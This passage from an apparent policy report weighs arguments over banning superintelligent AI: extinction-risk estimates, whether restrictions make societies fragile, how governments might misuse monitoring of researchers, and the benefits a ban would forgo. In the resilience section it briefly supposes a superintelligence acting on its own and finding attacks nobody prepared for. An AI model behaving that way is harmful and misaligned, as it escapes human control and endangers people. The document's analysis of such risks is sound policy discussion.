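The probability of extinction matters more. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that no government accepts anything like that risk from nuclear power. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by studying its parts and past accidents. The 10% figure summarizes opinions about something that has never happened, and experts looking at the same evidence disagree widely. A government could reasonably take these opinions seriously enough to prepare for a ban, for example by tracking chips, without being convinced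 that it should impose one.

Uncertainty also weakens the case for research limits more than the case for a compute cap. A cap applies to the few developers closest to the supposed danger, while a ban on better optimisers would affect many people whose work might contribute to a superintelligence only after several further discoveries.

### Would restricting AI make societies more fragile?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should not try to stop powerful AI from spreading. The knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so they think such a policy would need extraordinary international coordination and would probably fail. While it lasted, it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Many businesses and public services would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw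 could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer to make society better able to cope with misuse of AI, for example by fixing software and strengthening defences against disease.

A treaty that bans the most powerful models for everyone would answer only part of the objection about fragility. Supporters can reply that fragility is mainly a problem when only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, and that such a treaty would give no company that privilege. But the MIRI draft would move chips into a limited number of monitored data centres and restrict training to approved methods, so people would still depend on fewer sites and more similar models.

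Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences would always keep up with attacks. Defending a whole population against a biological weapon may be much harder than making one. Even if software engineers could eventually secure every power station and hospital, attackers might get capable AI first. Resilience would also protect less against a superintelligence acting on its own than against a criminal using a chatbot, because the superintelligence might find attacks that nobody had prepared for.

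Narayanan and Kapoor see the falling cost of training as a reason not to rely on restrictions, while Scher and colleagues see it as a reason to restrict the research that lowers it. Governments could pursue both resilience and a compute cap, and better security would be useful even if the cap failed.

### Would governments misuse the power to monitor researchers?

To enforce research limits, a government needs to know who works on AI, where they work and roughly what they think about. It could use this information to silence critics or punish scientists who want to emigrate. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a charge of prohibited research was true, because the authorities would have a good reason to keep the evidence secret. The government could also use the treaty to present its surveillance as an international obligation.

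Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, the monitoring of training runs and the concentration of chips in a few places. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. To limit abuse by governments, Scher and colleagues would define the authorities' powers narrowly, make the use of those powers transparent and have several countries oversee them.

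This reply depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect. If nobody was going to build one soon, the ban would have created a surveillance system without preventing anything. The safeguards are also weakest in the countries where people most need them. Oversight by several countries might protect a researcher in a democracy, but if the Chinese government falsely accused a Chinese scientist, the United States could do little to help. The treaty's offer of asylum would help only those who could leave the country.

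Research limits would be less dangerous if governments applied them to institutions before individuals. Governments could inspect the code of a few large companies without questioning every graduate student, and they could fund safe work for researchers who had lost their jobs. They would miss some violations this way, but they would also have less power to abuse.

### What would people have to give up?

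Lord Patel told the House of Lords that faster AI progress could help scientists discover how proteins cause or prevent disease, and find new sources of energy. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman at that one narrow task. A ban could exempt such systems, so some of this research would continue. But any discovery that needed a more capable general-purpose model would have to wait, perhaps for decades. Patients who could have benefited from it would be harmed by the delay, even if the ban was the right decision.

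Supporters of a ban, such as Miotti, think slowing AI in general is not enough and want a prohibition aimed only at superintelligence. A general slowdown would delay useful and dangerous systems alike, and developers could still build a superintelligence a few years later. A targeted prohibition would in principle delay far fewer useful systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

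How much harmless work a limit blocks depends on how precisely legislators can define the dangerous work. MIRI's draft treaty deliberately sets a low cap on compute because nobody knows how much would be dangerous, so it would also block many models that are far from superintelligent.

Both kinds of limit would also slow some safety research, though they would give researchers more time before anyone built a dangerous model.

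| Cost | Limits on development | Limits on research |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or delayed benefits | More capable general-purpose models | The same, plus cheaper training for permitted models |
| Economic losses | AI developers, chipmakers and their investors | The same, plus researchers who lose their careers |
| Secrets that inspectors might leak | Chip use, models and customer data | Unpublished ideas, code and experiment logs |
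| Free speech and teaching | Little effect | Bans on publishing, teaching and sharing methods |
| Surveillance of individuals | Little at first | Interviews, employment tracking and possibly monitoring software |

The last row could change, because inspectors enforcing a compute cap might eventually have to look for dangerous training on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be morally undesirable. They would rather restrict the research now, which might mean monitoring tens of thousands of specialists to avoid monitoring everyone who owns a computer. This is a serious argument for research limits even for someone who dislikes surveillance, but only if the limits slow progress enough. Otherwise, governments could end up monitoring both groups.
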